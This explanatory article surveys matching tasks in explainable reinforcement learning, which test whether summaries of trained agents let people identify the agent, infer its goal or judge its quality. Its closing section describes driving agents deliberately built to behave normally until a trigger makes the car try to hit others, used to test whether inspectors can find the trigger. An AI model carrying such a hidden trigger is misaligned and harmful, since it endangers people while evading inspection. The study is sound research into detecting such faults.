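# The matching task: testing whether an explanation lets people identify the agent it describes

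## What the matching task measures and why researchers use it

A matching task is an experiment that tests whether people can use an explanation of an AI agent. Each participant receives a summary of how one agent behaves, then picks that agent from a few options, usually short videos of different agents. The task comes from explainable reinforcement learning, a field that tries to make trained agents understandable to people. Researchers use it because the answers are right or wrong, unlike answers to a questionnaire about how clear an explanation seemed.

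*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) used trials in which participants read a paragraph about an agent that has to find a key in a small grid and open a door with it. The full paragraph, which appears in the 2025 preprint, describes an agent that turns towards the nearest key or door once it has spotted one and typically needs 15 to 25 steps when it succeeds. Participants then watched three videos of about 20 seconds, each showing a different agent, and picked the one they thought the paragraph described.

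The agent in this example is a program trained by reinforcement learning. It tried out actions, received a numerical reward for opening the door, and adjusted itself to get more reward. At each step it receives an observation (the part of the grid it can see) and takes one of six actions, such as moving forward, turning left or picking something up. An episode is one run, which ends when the door opens or after 70 steps. The agent's policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability for each observation, so the agent may act differently when it receives the same observation twice. A policy summary is a text or video meant to convey the overall behaviour the policy produces.

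The target is the video of the agent that the summary describes, and the other two videos are distractors. A trial consists of one summary, one set of options and one choice. The chance level is the share of trials a person would get right by guessing blindly. It equals one divided by the number of options, so it is one third with three videos.

Participants see a summary of many episodes and a clip lasting a few seconds, but never the policy itself. They have to work out what the described behaviour would look like in that clip.

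### Why behaviour needs summarising

An agent's policy covers every situation the agent might meet, which is usually far more than a person could review. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions and the readings of many sensors. An experienced driver will never have considered most of the possible combinations. People also can't easily fill the gaps by reasoning about the system, because their mental models of systems tend to be incomplete and unstable.

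Much work on explanation deals with single decisions, for example by explaining why a medical system prescribed a certain drug to a certain patient. A policy summary would instead show which treatments the system chooses across a range of patients. Amir and colleagues argue that people need this wider view before an agent acts, for instance when they choose between agents or decide how much autonomy to grant one.

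Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that if people simply watched the agent, much of the footage would be dull (a car stuck in traffic for an hour, for example) and they might give up before anything important happened. Their experiment also suggests that raw footage can mislead. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and asked participants which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf. Participants who saw clips from the start of play did particularly badly at choosing between the least and the most trained agent, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early on and that viewers saw this as recklessness.

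### Selected clips and written text

HIGHLIGHTS, the method that Amir and Amir proposed, builds a video summary out of moments when the agent's choice matters most. It relies on Q-values, which are the agent's own estimates of how much future reward it will collect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state *s* is the gap between the best and the worst available action:

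I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

The gap is small if every turn in a city leads to a similar arrival time, but large if missing a motorway exit adds half an hour to the trip. In Ms. Pac-Man, importance is high when a ghost is nearby.

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of states, replacing the least important one whenever it finds a more important one. It also saves the steps just before and after each state, because a viewer would learn little from a single frame. In the Pac-Man experiments, each summary had five clips of 40 states, drawn from 50 simulated games.

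This procedure can fill a summary with five versions of the same narrow escape. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so less important but different scenes can stay in the summary. In the hardest comparison in the Pac-Man study, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, participants picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with plain HIGHLIGHTS. Amir and Amir found no significant difference on the two easier comparisons.

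Both versions rely on the importance formula, so they can miss states that a person would call important if the agent is poorly trained and its Q-values are poor. *I Don't Think So* (2021) also explains that two agents will often agree on which states are important and may act alike in them, even if their overall ability differs greatly. Their videos can then look much the same, which is a problem for matching because participants need to see states that distinguish the agents.

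A written summary states generalisations about an agent's behaviour instead of selecting pieces of it. SySLLM, the system that Admoni and colleagues built, converts each observation and action into a sentence and has a large language model write a description from the resulting log. The description of one agent with a narrow field of view included a habit, labelled a right-wall method, of moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning. A viewer of selected clips would have to notice that pattern unaided, while a reader of the summary is told about it but has to trust that the language model found a real pattern.

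### Why a choice tells more than a rating

Researchers usually compare such summaries by asking people to rate them. In a typical questionnaire, participants rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that a summary clearly explained the agent's actions. These ratings are opinions, so they have no correct answer. In a matching trial, participants pick the agent they think the summary describes, and the researcher knows which agent that is, so a participant who has misunderstood the summary can get it wrong.

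Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, make the general case for measures of this second kind. They object that researchers often declare an explanation successful based on ratings, without testing whether it helps its intended users. Ratings may also change with the wording of a question and with who answers it, which makes results hard to reproduce. Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring actionability, which they define as "the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour". They argue that a study should first settle what the explanation is for and who will use it, and then observe what those people do.

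Psychologists call a deliberately empty explanation placebic. In a chess experiment from *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a placebic message told learners that the recommended move was the most advantageous, which they already knew. The useful message said that the move forked the king and rook.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits. A third received useful explanations, a third placebic ones and a third none. On a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. People given useful explanations did clearly better than those given placebic ones, yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

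The advantage of useful explanations over no explanations was statistically significant for bonus payments, which depended on accuracy, but not for years of error. Ratings of whether the explanations had been helpful showed neither a clear difference nor a clear equivalence. Regardless of group, people who made smaller errors tended to rate the practice section and the explanations more highly. Participants had seen their errors and bonuses before they filled in the survey, so some of these ratings may reflect how the test had gone.

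Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) provide evidence closer to policy summaries in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They asked 100 people to work out which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Participants were right 53.0% of the time when shown a video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation, but only 28.7% of the time when given a sentence naming its next action, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet their average ratings of how well they had understood the two explanations were 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

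Ratings sometimes agree with task performance. In the Pac-Man study by Amir and Amir, participants chose better agents with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and on average they also rated the HIGHLIGHTS videos as more helpful. The wider literature is mixed. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which how explainable people found a system was closely related to their trust in it, but only modestly related to their accuracy on a task. A researcher cannot tell from ratings alone whether they match performance.

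Gyevnar and Towers would keep the questionnaire. They accept that ratings measure people's preferences, which affect whether anyone will adopt an explanation method. They also want researchers to compare the ratings with answers from the matching task, because someone who feels well informed but is wrong may be worse off than someone who received no explanation.

Matching is one of several objective measures. Researchers can also ask participants to predict an agent's next action or answer factual questions about its behaviour. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used factual questions about teams of robots, such as which robot was most likely to complete a task. Participants averaged 4.25 correct answers out of six with the paper's new summaries and 3.1 with an existing format. A matching task needs no such list of questions, and it can give the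 same options to people who have read a text and people who have watched a video. But it is somewhat artificial, because few people outside a laboratory ever have to identify an agent from a line-up. A correct match therefore meets the demand for an observable, checkable response more fully than the demand for a realistic purpose.

### Usable information

A correct match indicates that the summary held information the participant could use. This idea of usable information comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which starts with the example of an intercepted message in code. In classical information theory, the encrypted message carries a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher it. But it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Xu and colleagues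 therefore measure information relative to what a particular observer can compute. By this measure, processing can create usable information. Deciphering the message adds no information in the classical sense, but it lets the reader use what was already there.

A policy summary does something similar. A complete log of an agent's episodes contains all the information in any accurate summary of them, but hardly anyone could read thousands of lines of observations and actions and then recognise the agent in a video. Similarly, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal decision-maker who already has a model's inputs and prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. If explanations help people who have the same information, it is because people do not extract everything from it by themselves.

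In a matching task, usable information is what readers can use from the summary to choose correctly. The amount depends on the conditions of the trial as well as on the summary.

People generalise from an agent's behaviour in different ways. After watching a few clips, one person may expect the agent to repeat the same actions in similar places, while another may infer the agent's goal and reason from that. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people use different approaches in different contexts, and that summaries designed for the approach they are using can improve their performance.

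The agents offered as options matter just as much. Suppose people read only that the agent heads for the key. They can rule out an agent that moves at random, but not one that follows the wall to fetch the key.

Time also limits how much of an explanation participants can use. The written summary of the key-and-door agent has seven numbered points, and a hurried participant may absorb two of them. One point describes how consistent the agent is across episodes, which participants can't check in a 20-second clip of a single episode. They might be able to use that point if the videos were longer.

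### Liked, identifying and true

It is easy to confuse whether people like a summary, whether they can identify the agent from it, and whether it is true, but each needs its own test. Ratings and stated preferences show whether people like the summary, and matching shows whether they can identify the agent from it. Testing whether it is true requires comparing its claims with what the agent does.

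Admoni and colleagues tested all three and got differing results. Although 75.5% of participants preferred the written summaries to the videos, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they picked the right agent. Experts who checked the written summaries endorsed most of the claims, but all of those who reviewed one agent rejected the statement that it frequently checked for walls in its path.

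A summary can be true without helping participants identify the agent. For example, "The agent moves around the grid and sometimes turns" fits every video in the trial, so participants who rely on it will score at chance. Participants can still pick out the target from a partly false summary, because they need only one recognisable detail. Someone could read an invented sentence about checking for walls, find nothing in the videos that confirms or contradicts it, and choose correctly using the next sentence.

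## A full example: written against video summaries

The user study in *From Actions to Words* compared text summaries from SySLLM with video summaries from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The researchers asked people which kind they preferred, then tested whether people could recognise an agent from its summary. SySLLM generated summaries of nine agents in six simulated environments, but the study covered only three agents, all from the key-and-door environment, MiniGrid Unlock.

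### Making the text and the video

To produce the text, the researchers ran each agent for 50 episodes. A rule-based program then described every step in words, listing the objects the agent could see, where they were relative to the agent, and which action it took next. Each log entry also gives the reward so far, the step number and the episode number. The fastest agent's log has about 1,000 entries and the slowest agent's has about 3,500.

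The researchers gave the log to a large language model, OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo, along with the rules of the environment and a list of things to look for. The list included recurring patterns, the number of steps the agent needed, how random its actions looked and how far it seemed to see. The researchers revised these instructions over several rounds, partly because some early summaries were too generic. In the final version, they asked for a text that non-technical readers can follow, with specific observations and figures instead of trivial statements. If a log is too long for the model to process at once, SySLLM splits it, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries.

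A language model can give a different answer each time, so the researchers had it write ten summaries of each agent and chose one by a fixed rule. They used a second model to turn each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then averaged the ten embeddings and kept the summary whose embedding was fifth closest to the average. In their view, summaries near the average tend to be general, while those further away include details that apply only in particular situations. The rule compares the summaries only with one another, so it doesn't measure their accuracy.

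For the video, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked 20 moments from 300 runs of an agent and showed each with a few neighbouring steps. The video drew on six times as many runs as the text, although viewers saw only short excerpts.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV normally ranks moments by the agent's Q-values, but the published paper doesn't explain where the Q-values in this study came from. The researchers trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which doesn't learn a separate Q-value for each action, and the random agent had learned nothing. Anyone repeating the study would need to work out how to obtain Q-values for these agents.

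### The three agents

In Unlock, the agent earns a reward close to 1 for opening the door, and the reward shrinks the longer it takes. The goal-directed agent sees an area of 7 by 7 squares. The short-sighted agent trained on the same task but sees only 3 by 3 squares, so it often has to search for the key. The random agent ignores what it sees and picks every action with equal probability. The researchers measured performance over 500 episodes:

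| Agent | Success rate | Average steps per episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 0.93 | 20.25 | 0.73 |
| Short-sighted | 0.77 | 44.43 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.00 | 70.00 | 0.00 |

Failed episodes last the full 70 steps and push the averages up. In successful episodes, the goal-directed agent takes about 17 steps on average to open the door, and the short-sighted agent takes about 37. A viewer could often tell the two apart by speed alone if the clip showed a whole episode. The written summary of the goal-directed agent helps because it gives a typical length for a successful run.

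The written summary of the random agent describes unstructured behaviour, in which the agent repeats unnecessary actions, tries the door several times, and picks up keys only to drop them again. Few people would confuse this agent with either of the trained ones, so it is easy to recognise or rule out.

The summaries of the two trained agents overlap more. The summary of the short-sighted agent attributes its decisions largely to what is immediately in view and describes it as reacting only to nearby objects. But the summary of the goal-directed agent also describes its decisions as "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision" and includes the inference that it can't see very far. This isn't exactly false, since both agents see only part of the grid, but a participant who relied on that sentence when reading about the goal-directed agent could easily have picked the short-sighted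 one. The number of steps or the short-sighted agent's right-wall habit would have been a better guide.

### What participants did

Participants first went through a tutorial on the rules of Unlock and took a quiz on them. They then did a preference task, followed by the matching task.

In the preference task, each person watched a 120-second video of full episodes played by one agent, either the goal-directed or the short-sighted one. They then saw a summary of that agent in one format and rated it from 1 to 7 on eight scales, including clarity, completeness, usefulness and accuracy. They did the same for the other format. Finally, they chose the summary that better reflected the agent's policy and said how much better it was. The video gave them some basis for judging whether a summary was accurate.

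The matching task had three trials. In the first trial, Q1, participants had to find the goal-directed agent. The target in Q2 was the random agent, and in Q3 it was the short-sighted one. Each trial offered three 20-second videos, and the study used only three agents, so the distractor videos presumably showed the other two. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and wrote down their reason.

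Everyone rated both formats in the preference task, which makes that part a within-participants design. The matching task was between-participants: each person received either three texts or three videos. The researchers combined the two tasks into four conditions:

| Condition | Order in the preference task | Agent in the preference task | Summaries in the matching task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text, then video | Goal-directed | Text |
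| 2 | Text, then video | Short-sighted | Text |
| 3 | Video, then text | Goal-directed | Video |
| 4 | Video, then text | Short-sighted | Video |

Everyone who used texts in the matching task had seen the text first in the preference task, so the design can't fully separate the effect of format from the effect of order.

Every participant also started the matching task with some knowledge of one target. People in conditions 1 and 3, for example, had already watched the goal-directed agent for two minutes and seen summaries of it in both formats. They could use that knowledge, as well as the summary in front of them, to answer Q1.

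### Recruitment, exclusions and pay

The researchers recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were native English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. This makes it less likely that poor English held back those who worked from a text, but the results may not carry over to people reading in a second language.

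The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under 300 seconds, which left 192 participants (94 women, average age 36.4). An even split would have put 96 people in each format for the matching task and 48 in each of the four conditions.

A limit of 300 seconds is lenient. The long video in the preference task lasts 120 seconds, and the nine clips in the matching task last 180 seconds altogether. Watching these once, one after another at normal speed, would take 300 seconds, without counting the tutorial, the quiz, the summaries, the ratings and the written reasons. The limit would catch people who clicked straight through, but someone who took seven or eight minutes could have skipped much of the material and still been counted.

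Participants earned £3.75, plus a £1 bonus if they got all three trials of the matching task right. Someone guessing at random would earn the bonus about once in 27 attempts. The bonus was worth more than a quarter of the basic pay, so participants had a reason to study the summaries and clips carefully. The preference task had no equivalent incentive.

### People preferred the text

The written summaries received higher ratings on all eight scales. The researchers used a paired t-test, which is based on the difference between the two ratings each person gave. The overall difference was almost certainly not due to chance (t = 13.99, p < 10⁻³³).

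When asked directly, 145 of the 192 participants (75.5%) preferred the text. The average rating was 5.97 on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant the text was better by the maximum amount. These figures cover only the two trained agents, because nobody rated summaries of the random agent in the preference task. The result might have been different for an agent with no strategy to describe.

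Participants' comments suggest why they liked the text. One had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners in the video and felt that the written summary explained why. However, that explanation is the language model's interpretation, because the model had no access to the calculations behind the agent's choices.

The lead author, Admoni (2026), argues in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, an outline of doctoral research that includes this study, that it becomes harder to assess whether an explanation is faithful to the agent's behaviour as the explanation becomes more abstract and fluent. For example, the summary of the goal-directed agent opens by referring to 70 episodes, although the researchers logged only 50. The model may have picked up the number from its instructions, which mention a limit of 70 steps. The error wouldn't affect anyone's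 choice of video, but a reader with only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Both groups could match, with no clear winner

In the matching task, participants in both groups did better than the one third expected from guessing. Chi-square tests, which check whether the split between right and wrong answers differs between two groups by more than chance would explain, found no significant difference between text and video in any of the three trials. The 2026 paper leaves out the test statistics, but the 2025 preprint gives them:

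| Trial | Target | Chi-square | p | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Goal-directed | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.58 |
| Q2 | Random | 0.67 | 0.413 | 0.76 |
| Q3 | Short-sighted | 0.73 | 0.394 | 1.39 |

The p-value for Q1 means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up about 30% of the time if the two formats were equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when this figure is below 5%.

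The odds ratio measures the size of the difference between the two groups. It is one group's odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of people who were right divided by the number who were wrong, divided by the other group's odds. A ratio of 1 means the groups did equally well. The ratios for Q1 and Q2 are below 1, and the ratio for Q3 is above 1. If the researchers calculated all three in the same direction, the format that did worse with the goal-directed and random agents did better with the short-sighted one. The ratios alone don't show which format that was, because a ratio of 0.58 for text against video is the same result as 1.72 for video against text.

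An odds ratio is also hard to translate into a practical difference without knowing the accuracy of at least one group. If 90% of one group had answered Q1 correctly, a ratio of 0.58 would put the other group at 84%, a fairly small gap. If 60% of the first group had answered correctly, the same ratio would put the other at 47%, a gap that would matter much more. The published paper shows the accuracy rates in a bar chart with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't print the percentages. A study of this kind should report the number of correct answers in each group for each trial, which would take only six numbers.

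*From Actions to Words* describes people in its introduction as performing "equally well or better" with the text. The tests don't support "better", and finding no difference between two formats is weaker evidence than showing they are equal. Admoni's summary of the same project mentions the strong preference for the text and its agreement with experts' descriptions, but leaves out the matching results.

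In Q3, the trial whose target was the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were more confident in their choice than people who had watched the video (t = 3.42, p = 0.0008). Confidence didn't differ significantly for the other two agents. The researchers take the Q3 result as a sign that the text gave people stronger cues for interpreting behaviour. But the text group wasn't significantly more accurate in that trial, so the text may only have made people more confident. A definite statement about how the agent moves could do that whether or not it helped them find the right video.

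### Differences between the preprint and the published paper

The two versions give some conflicting details that matter to anyone repeating the study. For example, the language model's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies between attempts, is 0.2 in the preprint and 0.5 in the 2026 paper. They also differ on how much the goal-directed agent can see, which is every square in front of it according to the preprint but an area of 7 by 7 squares according to the paper.

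The researchers seem to have changed the description without running a new experiment. Both versions report the same success rates and episode lengths for the three agents, list the main points of the agents' written summaries in the same words, and give the same preference result. Participants can only have read one set of summaries, so at most one of the two temperatures is right for the texts they saw. The researchers' published code is the obvious place to look for the settings they used.

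## Choosing what participants match: videos, goals or descriptions

In the trials described so far, participants saw a summary and chose a video. Researchers have also shown people an explanation and asked for the agent's goal, or shown a record of behaviour and asked which description fits it. In a related task, people see two agents and judge which is better. All four tasks have right answers, but each requires people to know different things.

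| Task | Participants see | They choose | To be right, they must | They can be right without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to video | A summary of one agent | A video | Work out what the described behaviour would look like | Knowing what the agent is trying to achieve |
| Explanation to goal | An explanation of one agent's behaviour | A goal from a list | Infer what the agent is trying to achieve | Being able to recognise how it goes about it |
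| Behaviour to description | A clip or log of one agent | A written description | Interpret the behaviour and tell the descriptions apart | Being able to predict what the agent does elsewhere |
| Choosing the better agent | Summaries of two agents | One of the agents | Judge which agent performs better | Being able to recognise either agent again |

### From a summary to a video

The key-and-door study, which Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir first described in *SySLLM* (2025), used this form. The form works with almost any agent that researchers can film.

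Participants can identify the agent without knowing its goal. For example, they could spot the short-sighted agent's habit of following the right-hand wall without realising that it was looking for a key. This hardly mattered in Unlock, because a tutorial had told everyone the aim of the game, but it would matter a great deal if the agent's aim were in doubt.

The task may also be harder for some participants than for others. People who read a text have to imagine what the behavior it describes would look like, while people who watched a video summary can compare one video with another. If both groups score the same, the readers may have needed to understand more to reach that score.

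### From an explanation to a goal

Researchers can give an agent a different goal by changing what earns it a reward. Towers and colleagues did this with four Ms. Pac-Man agents:

- Eat dots: the agent gets +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: it gets +1 for each energy pill and +1 for each ghost it eats while the ghosts are blue.
- Survive: it gets +0.5 for every time step without losing a life.
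- Lose a life: it gets −0.5 for every time step it stays alive, so it does best by dying quickly.

One of the goals was to lose a life, which no sensible player would try to do. The researchers included it to see whether people can recognise behaviour that makes no sense to them, as someone debugging an agent might have to.

They took 20 game positions and produced explanations of what each of the four agents would do there, which gave 80 questions for each type of explanation. Anyone who ignored the explanation and answered from the position alone could expect to be right only a quarter of the time, because every position came up with all four goals. Each of the 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation:

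| Explanation | What it contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | A video of the agent playing on from a similar position during training | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence naming the agent's next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced the next move | 22.5% |

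The video was the only explanation with which people scored above chance (25%) for all four goals. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with at most nine for any other explanation.

The sentence and the saliency map are each about a single move, which could usually serve several goals. An agent that turns left might be heading for a dot or running from a ghost. Among people shown the sentence, those who answered correctly tended to take longer than those who answered incorrectly. Towers and colleagues think the slower people spent the extra time imagining how the move might serve each goal.

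### What the averages conceal

Accuracy also varied by goal. With the video, participants correctly identified the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the agent that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent about as often as they identified it correctly. The two goals lead to overlapping behaviour, since an agent chasing ghosts also runs over dots.

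The reward forecast reached 50.5% accuracy for the agent trained to lose a life and stayed close to chance for the others. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus sign could pick the right goal without understanding how the agent played. Without that goal, the forecast's average would fall to about 30%. Including a second goal with negative rewards would have prevented participants from identifying the agent by the minus sign alone.

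The next-action sentence did best for the survival goal, at 46.5%, but probably more because participants favoured that answer than because the explanation helped them. They chose survival 144 times out of 400, although it was correct only 100 times, and this raised their score on the questions where it was correct. The researchers made each goal correct equally often, so the habit couldn't raise the overall score, but it could easily mislead someone who looked only at the survival questions.

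Saliency maps failed differently. For every goal, participants' most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that influence the neural network for a given goal differ from the parts people think matter. If so, a viewer could read the map carefully and still choose the wrong answer.

### Deciding which goal is correct

The answer key in this kind of study comes from the reward function, which defines what the researchers trained the agent to do, but the agent may not have learned to do it well. Towers and colleagues had seen their agents make moves that looked poor given their goals, and a participant who reasoned sensibly about such a move could be marked wrong.

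Reward values can also be a poor guide to an agent's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found that a *Pac-Man* agent with no special weighting concentrated on normal pills because there were far more of them, even though each was worth less than a power pill or a ghost. The researchers therefore studied each agent's actions and Q-values over several full games before deciding what it preferred. Anyone designing a goal-matching study should do the same.

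Their participants compared an agent's priorities in pairs rather than choosing from a list of complete goals. For example, they judged whether a driving agent prioritized speed or keeping to the right-hand lane, or was indifferent between them. Some participants saw only short clips of the agent. Others saw still images with a bar chart that split the agent's expected future reward into its sources, a technique called reward decomposition. Those who saw the bar charts did significantly better in both the driving environment and *Pac-Man*.

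Septon and colleagues concede that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task. Its bar charts showed how much reward the agent expected from each source, and participants had to say which source the agent valued more. The charts might well have been less useful to someone trying to pick the agent out of three videos. A comparison between explanations can therefore depend on the task as much as on the explanations.

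In the extreme case, the explanation states the goal that participants are trying to identify. Gyevnar and Towers note that a goal-matching test partly rules out explanations that describe the agent's goal, even though users might find that description helpful. For example, before using a written summary in such a test, researchers would have to edit it if it said that the agent collects the key to open the door. They would also need to train a separate agent for every goal on the list, and the goals should not overlap.

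Even a perfect score on matching goals doesn't show that participants understand how an agent behaves, because agents with the same goal can behave very differently. In Unlock, the goal-directed and short-sighted agents were both rewarded for opening the door quickly, so a question about goals couldn't distinguish them the way a video could.

### From behaviour to a description

In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, Hong (2026) reversed the direction of the task. Hong trained a single policy to control hundreds of NPCs (computer-controlled video game characters) in a simple life simulation, where they work, eat, rest and socialise. Each character has a persona, a two- or three-sentence description of its occupation and personality, and the policy is meant to act differently depending on the persona it receives.

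In a pilot study, 30 people read traces, which were lists of a character's actions under broad labels such as "read", "rest" and "eat". For each of 30 traces, participants chose which of two personas had produced it. They were right in 612 of 900 answers (68.0%, 95% confidence interval 64.9% to 71.0%), compared with 50% for guessing.

The average hides a wide spread:

| Share of people who chose correctly | Number of traces |
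|---|---|
| 80% or more | 15 |
| 70–79% | 2 |
| 40–69% | 8 |
| Below 40% | 5 |

For the five traces in the bottom row, more than 60% of readers chose the wrong persona. Unsure readers would have split about evenly, so something in these traces led them towards the other persona.

Hong blames the labels, which leave out much of what reveals a personality. A reader who sees "eat" can't tell whether the character had a hurried lunch at a desk or a long dinner with friends. The trace omits the time of day, the place, who was nearby and how the character acted. The simulation distinguishes between resting alone and resting with others, and between quick and slow meals, but the labels "rest" and "eat" don't include those distinctions, so an outgoing character and a shy one could produce the same list.

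Hong has since built a way to display traces with these details but hasn't yet tested whether people do better with them. Another possible explanation for the misleading traces is that the personas were instructions to the policy, whereas a policy summary describes what an agent has already done. If a character didn't follow its persona, readers could interpret its actions correctly and still be marked wrong.

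A separate test of 50 handwritten personas shows that this can happen. Hong compared each character's three most frequent actions with the actions its persona was supposed to favour. Twenty-two characters matched on at least two actions, 21 on one and seven on none. The pilot used different characters, but a similar failure rate there could account for some of the five misleading traces. Researchers could check for this by comparing each character's behaviour with its persona before showing anything to participants.

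People can also choose wrongly because they misread the options. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) tested a system that lets users search for clips of a driving agent by filling in a structured query, such as one for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4. In one task, participants watched a clip and chose which of four queries could have retrieved it. Around 90% of mistakes in this and two similar tasks came from either confusing being behind another car with having a car behind, or misunderstanding or ignoring conditions on what happened during the clip. These errors reveal problems with the query language and are weak evidence of how well people understood the agent.

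Matching behaviour to descriptions is practical when the descriptions are short. Researchers need to show only one piece of behaviour per trial, and they can test several wordings without recording new videos. The long summaries from the key-and-door study would tire participants, who would have to read three sets of numbered points without confusing them before each choice.

Participants also have the behaviour in front of them, so they only have to check which description fits it. Someone who read the description before seeing the agent act would have to work out what to expect from it. A correct match doesn't confirm every part of the description either. A participant might choose "a sociable chef who hates exercise" because the character spent the day talking to people, even though the trace showed nothing about exercise.

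### Choosing the better agent

*I Don't Think So* pointed out that separate video summaries of two agents can look much the same, and proposed a method called DISAGREEMENTS to address this. The method runs two agents together until they choose different actions in the same state, then lets each continue separately for a few steps. It shows viewers the cases where the agents end up in states of very different value.

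The researchers tested it on agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. They asked 74 people to compare three agents in pairs and say which performed better. The correct answer was the agent with the higher average score over ten games. The expert averaged 110,000, an agent that was worse at seeing oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and one with half as much training averaged 50,000. In all three pairs, participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS videos chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS videos.

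This tested people's judgement of quality. Some participants in the HIGHLIGHTS group rejected the expert because it seemed "very indecisive", apparently after a clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs. They had noticed a real habit of the expert's and could probably have identified it among other agents that way, but they got the question wrong because they took the habit for a weakness.

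Conversely, a participant who sees one frog get further than the other can choose the better agent without learning anything that would identify it in a new video. Similarly, the Pac-Man experiment by Amir and Amir showed that HIGHLIGHTS helps people choose a stronger player, but it did not show that they could recognise one.

Questions about quality also need an agreed standard. A game score provides one, although a gap of 5,000 points over ten games is a weak basis for ranking the two weaker Frogger agents. Outside games, there may be no agreed standard. As *I Don't Think So* notes, one buyer may want a self-driving car that puts safety first, while another would accept a little more risk for a faster journey. Neither choice is wrong, so a researcher would have to ask which car is safer or faster rather than which is better.

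The researchers took this approach in a second experiment, with 45 people and agents that drove on a motorway. They asked which of two agents showed a trait more strongly, and took the correct answers from the agents' reward functions. This comes closer to matching an explanation to a goal, because participants judge what an agent is like rather than whether they approve of it. Their answers still depend on which clips they see. One agent was rewarded for keeping its distance from other cars, but by coincidence every clip in its HIGHLIGHTS summary showed it in the bottom lane. Many viewers got a question about that agent wrong, probably because another agent in the comparison was rewarded for driving in that lane.

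A study can include both kinds of question if it reports the results separately, since a combined score could hide a difference between them. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues asked 133 people to describe the strategies of three Pac-Man agents and name the objects that mattered most to each. They then asked participants which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf. They treat the descriptions as evidence of people's mental models, and the choices as evidence of appropriate trust, meaning trust that fits what an agent can do. When the clips showed randomly sampled moments, saliency maps seemed to help people choose between agents but not describe their strategies, though the improvement in choosing was not statistically significant.

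### Fitting the task to the use

A good rule is to give participants the same material the explanation's users will have and ask them to make the same decision. Gyevnar and Towers similarly say that an explanation built for debugging may not help ordinary users decide how much to trust an agent.

Matching a summary to a video suits an explanation meant to help people recognise an agent's behaviour, such as a briefing for someone who will work alongside it. A developer who wants to know whether changing the rewards has altered an agent's priorities needs a test about goals. A game designer who writes personas would do better to show players the characters' behaviour and see whether they can tell which persona is which. If customers will use the explanation to choose a product, the study should ask them to choose between agents, and should state what counts as better.

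Inspection before release is harder to imitate, because the inspector may not know what is wrong or whether anything is. A goal-matching task can cover part of the job if the list contains the intended goal and some plausible failures. But participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study gave the wrong goal in 55 of 100 answers about the agent trained to lose a life, even with the video, the best of the four explanations. The correct goal was on their list, and it might not be on an inspector's.

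Amitai and colleagues came closer to a real inspection in a second study, with 13 graduate students. They built driving agents that behaved normally until a particular event triggered a fault. Eight students used the search system to investigate. All eight found one agent's trigger when they could choose from four options. With another agent, they saw two clips of the fault and knew that it made the car try to hit others, but had to work out the trigger without a list of options. Only four gave it exactly. The study was small and the two agents had different faults, so the missing list may not explain the whole drop, but students who could pick a trigger from a list clearly couldn't always identify one without it.

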